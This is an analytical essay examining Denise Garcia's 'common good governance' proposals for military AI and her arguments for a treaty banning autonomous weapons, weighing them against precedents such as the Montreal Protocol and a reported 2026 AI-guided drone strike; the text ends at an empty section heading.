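# Denise Garcia's common-good governance program for military AI

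## Who is Denise Garcia, and what problem does she want to solve?

Denise Garcia is a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University in Boston, where she studies arms control and international law. Since 2014 she has argued for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. Her broader, central claim is that states racing to build artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces all become less safe and need common rules to stop racing. In an interview about her book *The AI Military Race* (2023) for Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* (2023), she said that militarising AI faster risks making an already highly unstable international system more volatile. In the book she calls her answer "common good governance", in which governments and other bodies jointly create things that benefit all peoples.

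Garcia (2025), writing in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report from the Stockholm-based Global Challenges Foundation, bases her argument mainly on speed and secrecy. AI lets an army process information and respond faster than before, so its rivals build the same capability to avoid falling behind. Commanders on every side then have less time to check the system's output, and the system is least reliable in situations that its training data did not cover, as crises tend to be. Governments also hide what their systems can do, so each plans for the worst about the others. In Garcia's gravest case, an AI-assisted nuclear early warning system raises a false alarm, and leaders feel pressed to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

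International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten its neighbours into doing the same. Garcia's version is mostly a forecast. She writes that systems "could" fail and that wars "might" move at algorithmic speed. She offers no case in which military AI set off or worsened an international crisis. She also grants that the technology may bring faster responses and fewer casualties.

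Garcia's favourite comparison for military AI is the Cold War. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged rapid development to keep pace with Russia and China, and Garcia answered that it had "resurrected" the thinking that once produced more than 70,000 nuclear weapons. About 13,100 warheads remained in 2021. In *Stop the emerging AI cold war*, a column for *Nature*, Garcia (2021) warned that AI is in one respect a harder problem than nuclear weapons because it is already everywhere in civilian life. Inspectors can count warheads but not the copies of an image-recognition program, so the methods that shrank the nuclear arsenals will not carry over easily.

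### Weapons that choose and software that advises

Two drones might fly over the same road. The first films a truck. Software on the ground compares the footage with other intelligence, marks the truck as a probable rocket launcher and recommends a strike. An officer looks at the footage and approves or rejects the strike. The second drone carries similar software, but no officer is watching. Someone launched it an hour ago with instructions to destroy rocket launchers in that valley, and it picks out the truck and attacks.

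The first drone's software is a decision support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. The second drone is an autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot". For the usual definition of such a weapon, Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, draws on a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Under this definition, once someone switches the weapon on, it chooses its own targets and attacks them with no further human involvement.

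The line between machines that advise people and machines that decide for them is blurry. An officer who has ten seconds to decide, and who has seen a system make many good recommendations, may approve whatever it shows. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Garcia lists it among the dangers of decision support systems. Some weapons long in service already fire without a human decision for short periods. More than two dozen militaries have close-range defensive guns with an automatic mode, in which a computer fires at incoming missiles when there are too many for a human operator to handle. A person can switch this mode off, and few people want to outlaw these guns, so the definition alone does not identify what Garcia objects to. In her book, as quoted by Allison Pytlak in Global Policy's *Book Review*, Garcia says the problem is "the delegation of decisions to target and to kill",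 not military use of AI in itself.

Meaningful human control is the most common name for what should stay with people. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, and Garcia set out its three conditions in *Killer Robots* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2015). The attacker must have full information about the target area and the aim of the mission. A person must deliberately consider the decision to use lethal force. It must be possible to hold the people who weighed the information responsible for the attack. The officer who studies the footage of the truck probably meets these conditions, but the one with ten seconds may well fail the second, even though he pressed the button. People still dispute how much information and deliberation is enough, and Garcia still listed the question as unresolved in 2025.

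### Existing law, new norms and the consensus rule

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to both drones. It rests mainly on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two additional protocols of 1977. It requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions, such as giving a warning or choosing a less destructive weapon. In the case of the truck, somebody has to judge whether it is a launcher, who is standing beside it, and whether the strike can wait until the road is empty. Garcia's case for a prohibition starts from her doubt that software can make such judgments.

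A treaty binds only the states that join it, but much of Garcia's work concerns how treaties create norms that also influence other states. A norm, in her sense, is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Her best example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined, but Garcia noted in 2015 that it had not deployed such mines since the first Gulf War. Israel, which also never joined, decided against mining the barrier that separates it from the Palestinian territories. A Geneva activist told Garcia, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." Such norms can also weaken. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

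Sauer (2016) reported in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a UN treaty framework in Geneva that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 and have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal by formally objecting.

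The rule shapes a text long before anyone blocks it. The chair of the expert group circulates a draft, delegations ask for changes, and the chair revises the wording so that more of them can accept it. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) observed that during one session the group sometimes moved away from its objective in trying to bridge positions.

Garcia had closely studied a way around a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids arms transfers that would be used to commit war crimes. A group of states led by Mexico then took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, where more than 150 countries voted for it on 2 April. Garcia sees the same route for autonomous weapons, with a two-thirds majority instead of consensus. She says its weakness is that the major military powers may not take part.

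### From small arms to killer robots

Garcia worked on small arms before she turned to military AI. She took her doctorate in Geneva in 2006 and in the same year published *Small Arms and Security*, on emerging norms for guns and other light weapons. *Disarmament Diplomacy and Human Security* followed in 2011. The lack of rules in the arms trade bothered her. She opens an article for *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in Northeastern Global News' *Denise Garcia*, by describing an industry that makes seven to eight million firearms a year and loses a million of them to illicit dealers.

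Garcia publicly took up the issue of autonomous weapons three days before the first UN talks. In *The Case Against Killer Robots*, also for *Foreign Affairs*, Garcia (2014) called on the United States to lead the drafting of a ban. Fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so she pointed to forerunners. South Korea had guard robots on its northern border that could detect body heat and fire without an operator, although people were operating them at the time. Israel was developing the Harop, a drone designed to circle for hours and then select a target with its own sensor. Her third example was the X-47B, an experimental American naval drone that she expected to enter service by 2019, but it never did. In a companion article, *Killer Robots*, Garcia (2015) argued that haste was strategically important because Washington had little time to act before such weapons spread to other states,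 tyrants and hostile armed groups.

Garcia set out the theory in *Humanitarian security regimes*. In this literature, a regime is a set of rules and expectations that governs one area of relations between states. In Garcia's account, traditional arms control regimes regulate weapons based on military necessity and economic benefit, whereas humanitarian ones aim to reduce suffering and protect victims. She found that three conditions must be met for a humanitarian regime to emerge: the weapon must lose its legitimacy; governments, campaigners and international organisations must work on the problem together, usually led by one "champion state"; and states must care what others think of them.

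Landmines fit the model well. Red Cross surgeons documented the injuries, a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross undercut the claim that armies could not do without the weapon, and Canada then invited other governments to write a ban. Garcia thought autonomous weapons met most of the same conditions, but they had no victims yet. Without evidence like the amputees and ruined farmland that the mine campaign could show, she expected the work of campaigners and champion states to be "substantially harder".

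### Preventive security governance

Garcia responded to the missing victims by arguing for prevention. In *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, Garcia (2016) introduced the term "preventive security governance" to cover armed drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks. She defines it as "the codification of specific or new global norms, arising from existing international law", which make clear what behaviour everyone expects where rules are missing or imprecise. The definition doesn't mention timing, but her surrounding argument borrows from environmental law the idea that governments should act before the damage is certain.

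Garcia bases that argument on two premises. The first is that international security depends partly on regulating armaments, because all states gain when weapons are controlled or prohibited. The second is that more cooperation and openness about new lethal technologies bring more peace, and that a world without coordination or clear rules is less secure.

A sceptic will attack the first premise, because a state that leads in a technology may think it has more to gain from freedom than from rules. Garcia had acknowledged the year before that many scholars doubt governments will ever restrain weapons central to their national security. She links the premise to scholarship on institutions and non-proliferation, but the article does not test it against a case where a leading power had a real advantage to lose.

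Garcia argues for acting before anyone has been hurt because uncertainty itself does damage. If nobody can say who launched an attack, or who is responsible for a machine's choice of target, attacks become easier to order and the threshold for using force falls. In her 2025 essay, she adds that once armed forces have built their institutions around a technology, governments find it very hard to reverse course.

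"History works against preventive norm making," Garcia acknowledges, because evidence and campaigns drive most treaties, and both usually depend on harm that has already happened. States also tend to oppose pre-emptive bans on principle. She counts only two successes, the bans on expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. The first is doubtful, since British troops had already fired expanding bullets in colonial wars. That leaves blinding lasers as the only clear precedent, and few armies badly wanted them.

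She proposes to get past this obstacle by shifting the burden of proof. Campaigners would point to the harm a weapon may do to people, and those who want the weapon would have to show that its military usefulness justifies the risk. This is the precautionary principle applied to arms. Garcia conceded in 2015 that the principle still described what international law ought to be more than what it was.

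Garcia wavers on how large the legal gap is. Near the start of the article, she concedes that the new technologies have not opened "a gaping legal hole" and that existing law may suffice. By the end, she says current law "is not enough" for autonomous systems and that the surest path is a treaty prohibiting them. Her view that the old rules apply but are too vague to guide anyone links the two positions. Her one solid piece of evidence for this view is that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but only a handful do so regularly.

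### A scholar inside the negotiations

Garcia has taken part in many of the meetings she describes. By her own account in *Nature*, she has been an observer and adviser at UN meetings since 2014, and in 2017 she testified there for the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group linked to Germany's foreign ministry. Her biography at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies lists her as a member of the panel from 2017 to 2022 and of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The commission takes its name from the REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. She told Northeastern Global News (2024) that as a commissioner she had played "a very active role" in shaping the draft of the Blueprint for Action, a set of voluntary principles from the second summit. She was still a commissioner in December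 2025, when the Global Challenges Foundation, which she also advises, published her essay.

Garcia was vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars founded in 2009 that seeks limits on robot weapons, when her 2016 article came out. That title still often appears beside her name, including on her Northeastern University faculty page, but it is out of date. ICRAC now lists Jürgen Altmann, Elke Schwarz and Lucy Suchman as vice-chairs, under Peter Asaro.

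The abstract of her book, on Northeastern University's page *Denise Garcia, Professor of Political Science and International Affairs*, describes her as an "insider participant-observer". This position gives her material that few academics have. For *Humanitarian security regimes*, she spent a month each summer for five years talking to diplomats, UN staff and campaigners in Geneva, under a rule that let her use what they told her but not name them. Many of her footnotes therefore read only "private conversations", so readers have to take much of this material on trust.

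Her position also affects how far readers can rely on her appeals to expert opinion. In the 2016 article, she supports the case for prevention by citing the views of "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts whose knowledge guides states on technical questions. One example is a July 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Another is ICRAC, but her role as its vice-chair appears only in the author's note at the end.

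## What is common good governance, and how would it work?

In *The AI Military Race*, Garcia moves from single weapons to the larger problem of how states that distrust each other could agree on rules for a whole technology. Her answer combines three concepts. Humanity's security is the goal, common good governance is what governments and others do to reach it, and transnational networked cooperation is how they organise themselves to do so.

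Garcia developed the idea of humanity's security in *Warming to a New Definition and Call for Global Action* (2021), a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo. National security protects the state, while human security, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2012, protects individuals from poverty and despair as well as violence. Garcia keeps both and adds that people in one country are safe only if people in all the others are. She concludes that states should pool their resources, look after future generations and ecosystems, and act before threats fully develop. She also thinks states spend their money badly, since military budgets of about two trillion dollars a year did nothing to stop COVID-19.

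Garcia developed common good governance for pandemics and climate change, and the brief treats war as a less pressing danger. The idea is harder to apply to weapons. A virus threatens every country, so all of them gain when one contains it, but a new weapon may well protect its owner while threatening the owner's enemies. To apply the idea to military AI, Garcia has to show that the danger all countries share outweighs the advantage each gets from its own weapons.

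Common good governance means creating global public goods together. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The end of an epidemic meets both conditions, though a dose of vaccine meets neither. Garcia told Northeastern Global News that the new public goods should include a framework to govern AI and common rules for its military use. If such rules prevented an accidental war, even states that had refused to sign would benefit, so a state might prefer to let others restrain themselves.

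Allison Pytlak lists the five requirements of networked cooperation in her review for Global Policy. People need authoritative knowledge of the problem. Governments need a precautionary framework to act before the science is certain. Epistemic communities, the expert networks Garcia relied on in 2016, advise governments, and transnational advocacy networks campaign across borders. The last requirement, "cooperation to promote urgency", is the vaguest, but it seems to mean that all these people work together to stop governments from delaying.

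### Three pillars and a doubtful commons

Garcia turns the concepts into a plan in the book's concluding chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI* (2023). According to its abstract, the plan has three pillars. One is a norm that AI should serve peaceful purposes, which includes treating AI as a "global common" and adopting a treaty on autonomous weapons. Another is a way to assess risks, especially strategic instability, and act on them early. The third is a set of lessons from earlier cooperation on the oceans, the ozone layer, the polar regions, outer space and nuclear tests, and from earlier limits on weapons and methods of warfare.

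The idea of AI as a global common doesn't fit the usual meaning of the term well. *The Global Commons and Common Interests* (2021) defines the commons as areas beyond the jurisdiction and control of any state, such as the high seas, Antarctica and the Moon. Garcia lists the same places in *Protecting the Planet's Commons* (2021), another Toda brief, and argues that their special status comes from the ban on national claims. AI, however, has owners and runs on companies' computers in countries whose governments can regulate it. Garcia wrote in 2025 that private companies control its development. Diplomats could declare the deep seabed the "common heritage" of humankind before anyone had mined it, but with AI they would have to persuade governments and firms to give up something they already hold.

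Common heritage has had trouble even where it fits. In its full form, the doctrine forbids national claims and military use and requires states to share the benefits. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, calls it "something of a chimera" and blames the failure of the Moon Agreement on fears of redistribution. Garcia admits that common heritage is controversial and notes that US pressure led to changes in the law of the sea that many people saw as diluting the doctrine.

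Her other precedents vary in value. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept military activity off the continent, but no army depended on Antarctica. Outer space is a closer match to military AI, because two hostile powers had just acquired a new technology with obvious military uses. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and ten years later both superpowers accepted the Outer Space Treaty. But the treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and armed forces have relied on satellites ever since.

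The Arctic is the weakest of these examples. Garcia credited the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight Arctic states, with keeping the peace there, and wrote in August 2021 that Russia "tends to behave honourably" in it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other seven members suspended their participation. Her explanation also rested partly on force. She argued that Russia could not compete militarily with NATO in the region, which is the balance-of-power reasoning that humanity's security was supposed to replace.

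### The ozone agreements as a test

The ozone agreements are the strongest evidence for Garcia's method, and she credits them with unprecedented success in her brief. They concern chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the early 1970s, chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

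Authoritative knowledge about the ozone layer developed slowly and in public. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) dates the first World Plan of Action to March 1977 and the start of treaty negotiations to 1981. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which called on them to share research and data but did not require any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a finding that anybody with the right instrument could check.

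For military AI, the equivalent would be a shared record of failures, such as how often a system mistakes a tractor for a launcher or what it does when an enemy feeds it false data. Governments would have to share information they now classify. Even then, the figures might not stay useful for long. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why fear matters in governing military AI*, point out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast.

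Governments acted as a precaution in September 1987, when they adopted the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their production and use of the five most common CFCs and then halve both by 2000, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They also agreed to a freeze on three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Garcia stresses that nobody had yet conclusively proved that the chemicals were causing the damage. She is right, but the negotiators did have a plausible chemical mechanism and a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A government that applied the same caution to military AI would have to act without any comparable sign of damage, keeping a system out of service until its developers had shown that it worked in conditions unlike its training data.

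The ozone experts had an official role in which their assessments, now published every four years, informed later decisions, and the list of controlled substances grew from the first eight to nearly 100. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers have said that AI should not decide to kill people, but their statement is a moral position, and no government has promised to revise its rules in response to their findings. To match the ozone panel, states would have to appoint a body of experts, give it access to test results and commit to regular reviews.

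Military AI governance may have stronger advocacy behind it than the Montreal Protocol did. Garcia gives five reasons for the protocol's success, and campaigning is not one of them. She names the United States as the champion state, with help from a few European governments. American consumers had turned against aerosol sprays in the 1970s, but the ozone effort never had anything like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has worked for a treaty for more than a decade. The campaign still lacks a leading military power to champion its cause as the United States championed the protocol in 1987.

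The two cases differ most in urgency. Ozone negotiators went from their first meeting to binding cuts in six years. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014 and still have no binding agreement. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026), Horowitz reported that the United States and China were less engaged at a recent summit on military AI than before.

Funding and longer deadlines for developing countries also mattered in the ozone case. These countries got ten extra years to meet each obligation, because they argued that rich countries had emitted almost all the CFCs and that they needed the chemicals for their own growth. A Multilateral Fund supported ozone offices in 143 countries, and by 2011 developing countries had cut their consumption by more than 87 per cent, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). The Secretariat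 now reports 198 parties and a 99 per cent phase-out, or about 1.8 million tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does. On current policies, the World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

Garcia also praises the Montreal Protocol's text as "future-proof", and this may be its most useful lesson for military AI. In 2016 the parties added 18 hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone, and 164 parties have ratified that change. A military AI treaty that listed today's systems would be out of date within a few years, so it would need a similar procedure for adding new ones.

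### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs that kept refrigerators working, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell them. An army that gives up autonomous weapons can often use remotely piloted ones instead, which keeps a person in charge of each strike. But when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, the army has no equivalent substitute for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because that weapon works without the link.

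Violations of limits on military AI would be harder to detect than ozone violations or nuclear tests, because software leaves no similar physical traces. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, were rising again, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later led them to eastern China. Seismic stations can detect underground nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away because the explosions shake the ground. But the difference between a drone that waits for an officer's approval and one of the same model that attacks by itself may be a setting that a technician can change after an inspector has left.

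AI's civilian uses make this worse. The Montreal Protocol could phase out a chemical across almost all of its uses, but nobody proposes to phase out image recognition, which hospitals and car makers need. Rules for military AI therefore have to govern what people do with the technology, and conduct in war is much harder to observe than the output of a chemical plant.

The most serious difficulty is with the idea of a public good itself, because one side has a military advantage only if the other does not. *Global, selective, or both?*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals might both be safer if neither built AI weapons, but each gains by building them whatever the other does, so both build them and end up worse off. The paper concludes that cooperation can work only if it includes at least all the major military powers, and that each of them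 has a reason to stay out.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than controlling weapons. American officials calculated that preventing skin cancers at home would be worth far more than the cost of replacement chemicals, so cutting ozone-depleting chemicals made sense for the United States even if some other countries did nothing. The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with non-members, whereas a state that rejects a weapons treaty keeps the weapon and loses some reputation.

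Garcia's argument is stronger for preventing accidents than for limiting the pursuit of military advantage. If Russian software misclassifies a flock of birds as incoming missiles, Americans may die as well as Russians, so each side has an interest in the other's warning system being reliable. Rivals could agree on tests, hotlines and human checks for such systems while still competing over drones. Her framework treats the two problems together, although the ozone precedent supports cooperation on preventing accidents far more strongly than on limiting military competition.

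### What can start without a treaty

In the 2026 risk report, Garcia sets out a more practical list: confidence-building measures between states, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes people outside government. She wants permanent institutions to support these measures, with a standing dialogue in which states and others can share what they learn from high-risk uses. All of this would follow the principle of "responsibility by design", under which developers build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. The duty would continue throughout the system's life and extend to the institutions that use it. The phrase echoes *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of the global commission on which Garcia sits.

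The chapter is short and leaves the measures undefined, but states could start on much of the list immediately. A defence ministry can write safeguards into its next contract without asking any other country. Arguello gives practical advice of this sort in *Executive Summary*, a policy brief that grew out of UN discussions in Geneva in June 2026. She recommends that states check suppliers before they buy, make sure that systems can be audited, communicate about incidents and plan how to retire systems securely. She also warns that a state which imports military AI may come to depend on the seller, and lists five questions to ask before signing.

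Dialogue and confidence-building require at least two willing governments but not a ratified treaty. Garcia cites the Arctic states' 2011 search and rescue agreement as a confidence-builder. That agreement was a binding treaty, but a hotline for reporting stray drones could begin informally. Transparency is harder because a government that discloses information on its own gives its rivals intelligence and gets none in return. Garcia explains well how secrecy encourages governments to plan for the worst, but she does not say who should disclose first or how much.

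Legal accountability depends most on a treaty. A country can already prosecute its own commanders for unlawful attacks, whatever software they used, but it can hold other governments to new limits only if those governments have accepted the limits as binding. Garcia complains that the voluntary principles, including a political declaration endorsed by more than 50 states, carry no penalty for states that ignore them. A treaty would also lack penalties unless states agreed on how to enforce it.

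Her two sets of proposals are also mismatched. The book mainly calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the 2026 chapter is mostly about decision support systems. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover those systems, and it would do little about a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, the danger she considers gravest. Addressing that danger would depend entirely on the safeguards and confidence-building measures, and so on governments being willing to adopt them.

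### How reviewers received the book

Few academic reviews of the book exist, and the only full one found is Pytlak's favourable review in Global Policy. She praises Garcia for making technical and legal questions accessible and for acknowledging opposing views. She especially values the book's view from inside negotiating rooms. She also likes its method of looking for what has worked in other fields, which is similar to the one she used in her own study of cyber accountability.

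Pytlak's criticisms are mild. Readers who want a broad account of AI in armed forces may find the focus on autonomous weapons limiting, and the book may become outdated. It can also be "slightly repetitive", with concepts that become hard to follow because they return in different forms. This last problem matters more than she suggests, because a framework built on newly coined terms is difficult to test if their meaning shifts from chapter to chapter.

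Pytlak is not a neutral judge. According to the biographical note under her review, she used to sit on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose work the book highlights. She does not ask whether the agreements on the ozone layer and Antarctica are fair models for governing military competition, which a sceptic of arms control would probably ask first. No such sceptic appears to have reviewed the book at length.

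The book's jacket, as reproduced by the Australian bookseller Abbey's, carries three endorsements. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, calls the book "a must-read". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, finds it "inspiring and well-argued", and Robert Rotberg of the Harvard Kennedy School recommends it to military planners. Publishers choose such endorsements to sell books. Williams and Russell have both campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Rotberg edited the 2015 volume that includes Garcia's earlier chapter on peace in the Arctic.

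## Why does she want autonomous weapons prohibited, and do the arguments hold?

Garcia argued in 2016 that a ban on autonomous weapons should forbid armies to delegate the authority to kill to machines, whereas earlier treaties mostly dealt with a category of weapon because of the harm it did. Her ban would leave most hardware legal, including a drone that waits for an officer's approval before killing.

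Her later statements mostly fit this. Northeastern University describes the book as offering a path to a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2024, Northeastern Global News' *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications* described the aim as keeping people "in the loop" rather than banning the technology outright. But that wording is the reporter's, and in the same article Garcia complains about myths "delaying the process of a new treaty". If "the technology" means military AI in general, the two aims are consistent, because the treaty would ban attacks that no human has decided on but armies could keep using AI.

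The versions of the ban differ over defensive weapons. The one proposed in the 2015 open letter that Garcia quotes covers only offensive autonomous weapons, while the campaigners she cites beside it want to cover defensive ones too. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself would be legal under the letter's version, but a strict rule that a person must stay in the loop would outlaw it, since nobody approves each shot. Garcia's own formula arguably exempts the gun because it fires at missiles and not at people, but negotiators would have to make that exemption explicit.

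### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Autonomous weapons had no known victims when Garcia began making her case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructs the attack from accounts by Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station it was to pick its own target, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

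The evidence that the drone was autonomous is good, but it comes from one side of the war. Drones that investigators recovered in the city had cameras and no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed what it would attack. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and that the article does not show the one that killed three people.

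If the account is right, the drone barely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, and the software chose the specific object. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool". Until then, both armies had used AI at scale only for the last stretch of a flight, after a pilot had picked the target.

### Should a machine decide to kill?

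Garcia's moral argument is that only a moral agent may decide to kill, because the decision calls for compassion and an understanding of what a death means, and software has neither. An army therefore wrongs the people it attacks when it lets software select them, even if a soldier would have selected the same people. "When humans are reduced to data, then human dignity will dissipate," she told Northeastern Global News.

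She gives this argument legal force through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions at the end of the nineteenth century. Where no specific rule exists, the clause protects people in wartime under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Garcia concludes that a weapon can be legally unacceptable even if no treaty mentions it.

Existing weapons can't deliberate either. An artillery shell hits whoever is there, and some of the experts in Kramer's report argue that armies should be required to put AI in future weapons, because a weapon that can detect what it is about to hit may avoid mistakes that other weapons can't. Garcia grants that a machine without anger or fear could be useful in some situations. Her best reply would be that a gunner chooses the place and time of a strike and can consider who is likely to be there, while someone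 who launches an autonomous weapon leaves part of that choice until after the launch, when no person is considering who might be hit.

Garcia relies too heavily on the Martens Clause, which is a good reason to negotiate a treaty but a poor substitute for one. She cites the International Court of Justice, which confirmed in 1996 that the clause binds all states. In the same opinion, the court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. If public conscience did not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal, it is unlikely to do so for autonomous weapons. Garcia also conflates the clause with the separate rule against causing superfluous injury. Her evidence of public conscience is weak because it consists largely of open letters, including a pledge that 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals had signed by March 2021, and the people who sign such letters are not a representative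 sample of the public.

The Zaporizhzhia strike does not settle the moral question, because the drone was searching for tanks, not people. But a ban limited to weapons that target people would have allowed this drone, even though it killed three people.

### Who answers for an attack?

Garcia also argues that autonomous weapons would create a "responsibility vacuum". The law punishes people for unlawful killings, but when a machine makes the final choice, there may be nobody to punish. She considers the manufacturer, the programmers, the commander and the soldier who launched the weapon, and finds that none of them is clearly responsible.

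Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, answers that an AI system is a tool and that people remain responsible for how they use it. A commander who sends a weapon into a town has made a decision, whatever the weapon does next. States remain responsible too. As Garcia's own article explains, a state is responsible for any breach of its obligations that the law attributes to it, whether or not anyone has found a guilty individual.

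A smaller gap remains, because prosecutors generally have to prove what a person intended or knew to convict them of a war crime. Prosecutors may therefore fail if a commander relied on a weapon that had passed its tests and it then did something nobody foresaw. As Garcia argued in 2025, the problem gets worse when even its makers can't understand the system's reasoning. A ban would close this gap, but so might a rule that held whoever launches such a weapon responsible for what it hits. Garcia does not explain in the 2016 article why she prefers the ban.

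The Zaporizhzhia strike also does not seem to have left an accountability vacuum. Somebody chose the petrol station and somebody trained the software to look for propane tanks, and a court could examine both decisions. It would be difficult to catch the Russians who made them, but that is just as hard after an ordinary missile strike.

### Can software apply the law of war?

Garcia argues that international humanitarian law requires judgments that depend on an understanding of context that present AI lacks, so an army that hands them to software will break the law. She thinks proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is "probably unworkable" for such weapons because it requires subjective judgment as circumstances change. Her more technical concerns are that training data may over-represent certain regions or kinds of conflict, that enemies can feed a system false inputs,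 and that nobody can predict what happens when algorithms from different countries interact in battle.

Garcia's opponents would rather rely on existing law. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, take this position in a 2013 paper that Garcia cites in her notes, subtitled "Why a ban won't work and how the laws of war can". US officials have argued for rigorous testing and careful design. Garcia replies that this "looks good on paper" but that algorithms are unlikely ever to absorb the complexity of war.

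That answer is a prediction about technology, and AI has improved very quickly since she made it. She seems aware of the risk, since she wrote in 2016 that even if autonomous weapons one day complied with IHL, they would still violate other parts of international law. At that point the legal argument becomes the moral one again. The legal argument also doesn't apply to every weapon. A torpedo that attacks only warships, in waters that civilian vessels have left, needs very little judgment about civilians. Garcia's premises support strict limits on where a military may use autonomous weapons and against what targets, but not a total ban.

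Relying on existing law also has a weakness, because it works only if governments want to apply it. States review new weapons in secret, if at all. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality". A treaty would leave less to such an official's discretion, though it would not make him more law-abiding.

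The Zaporizhzhia case supports this argument more than it supports Garcia's others. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. If that was a mistake, the people who programmed the drone made it, and the software carried it out. But nothing in the reported design would have let the drone notice a young woman running for shelter and break off its attack. A pilot with a video link could have done so, though nobody can know whether a Russian pilot would have. The crash itself is weaker evidence, because piloted drones also hit walls.

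### Two old bans

Garcia's two precedents for an early prohibition, the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, both have weaknesses. British troops were already using expanding bullets when Britain voted against the 1899 ban, and Britain accepted it only in 1907. The laser ban came only just in time, since a Chinese company was already marketing a blinding laser in 1995, when states agreed to the ban.

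The larger problem with the precedents is that, by Garcia's own account, states banned both weapons for causing "superfluous injury", meaning suffering beyond any military purpose. An autonomous weapon may fire an ordinary bullet, which causes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it. So the precedents show that states can act early, but the reason for those bans does not apply to autonomous weapons.

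The laser ban does help Garcia's case in a way she doesn't mention in the article. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Everybody wanted to keep laser technology, and negotiators banned one use of it. Garcia needs them to do the same with AI.

### Would wars start more easily and spread faster?

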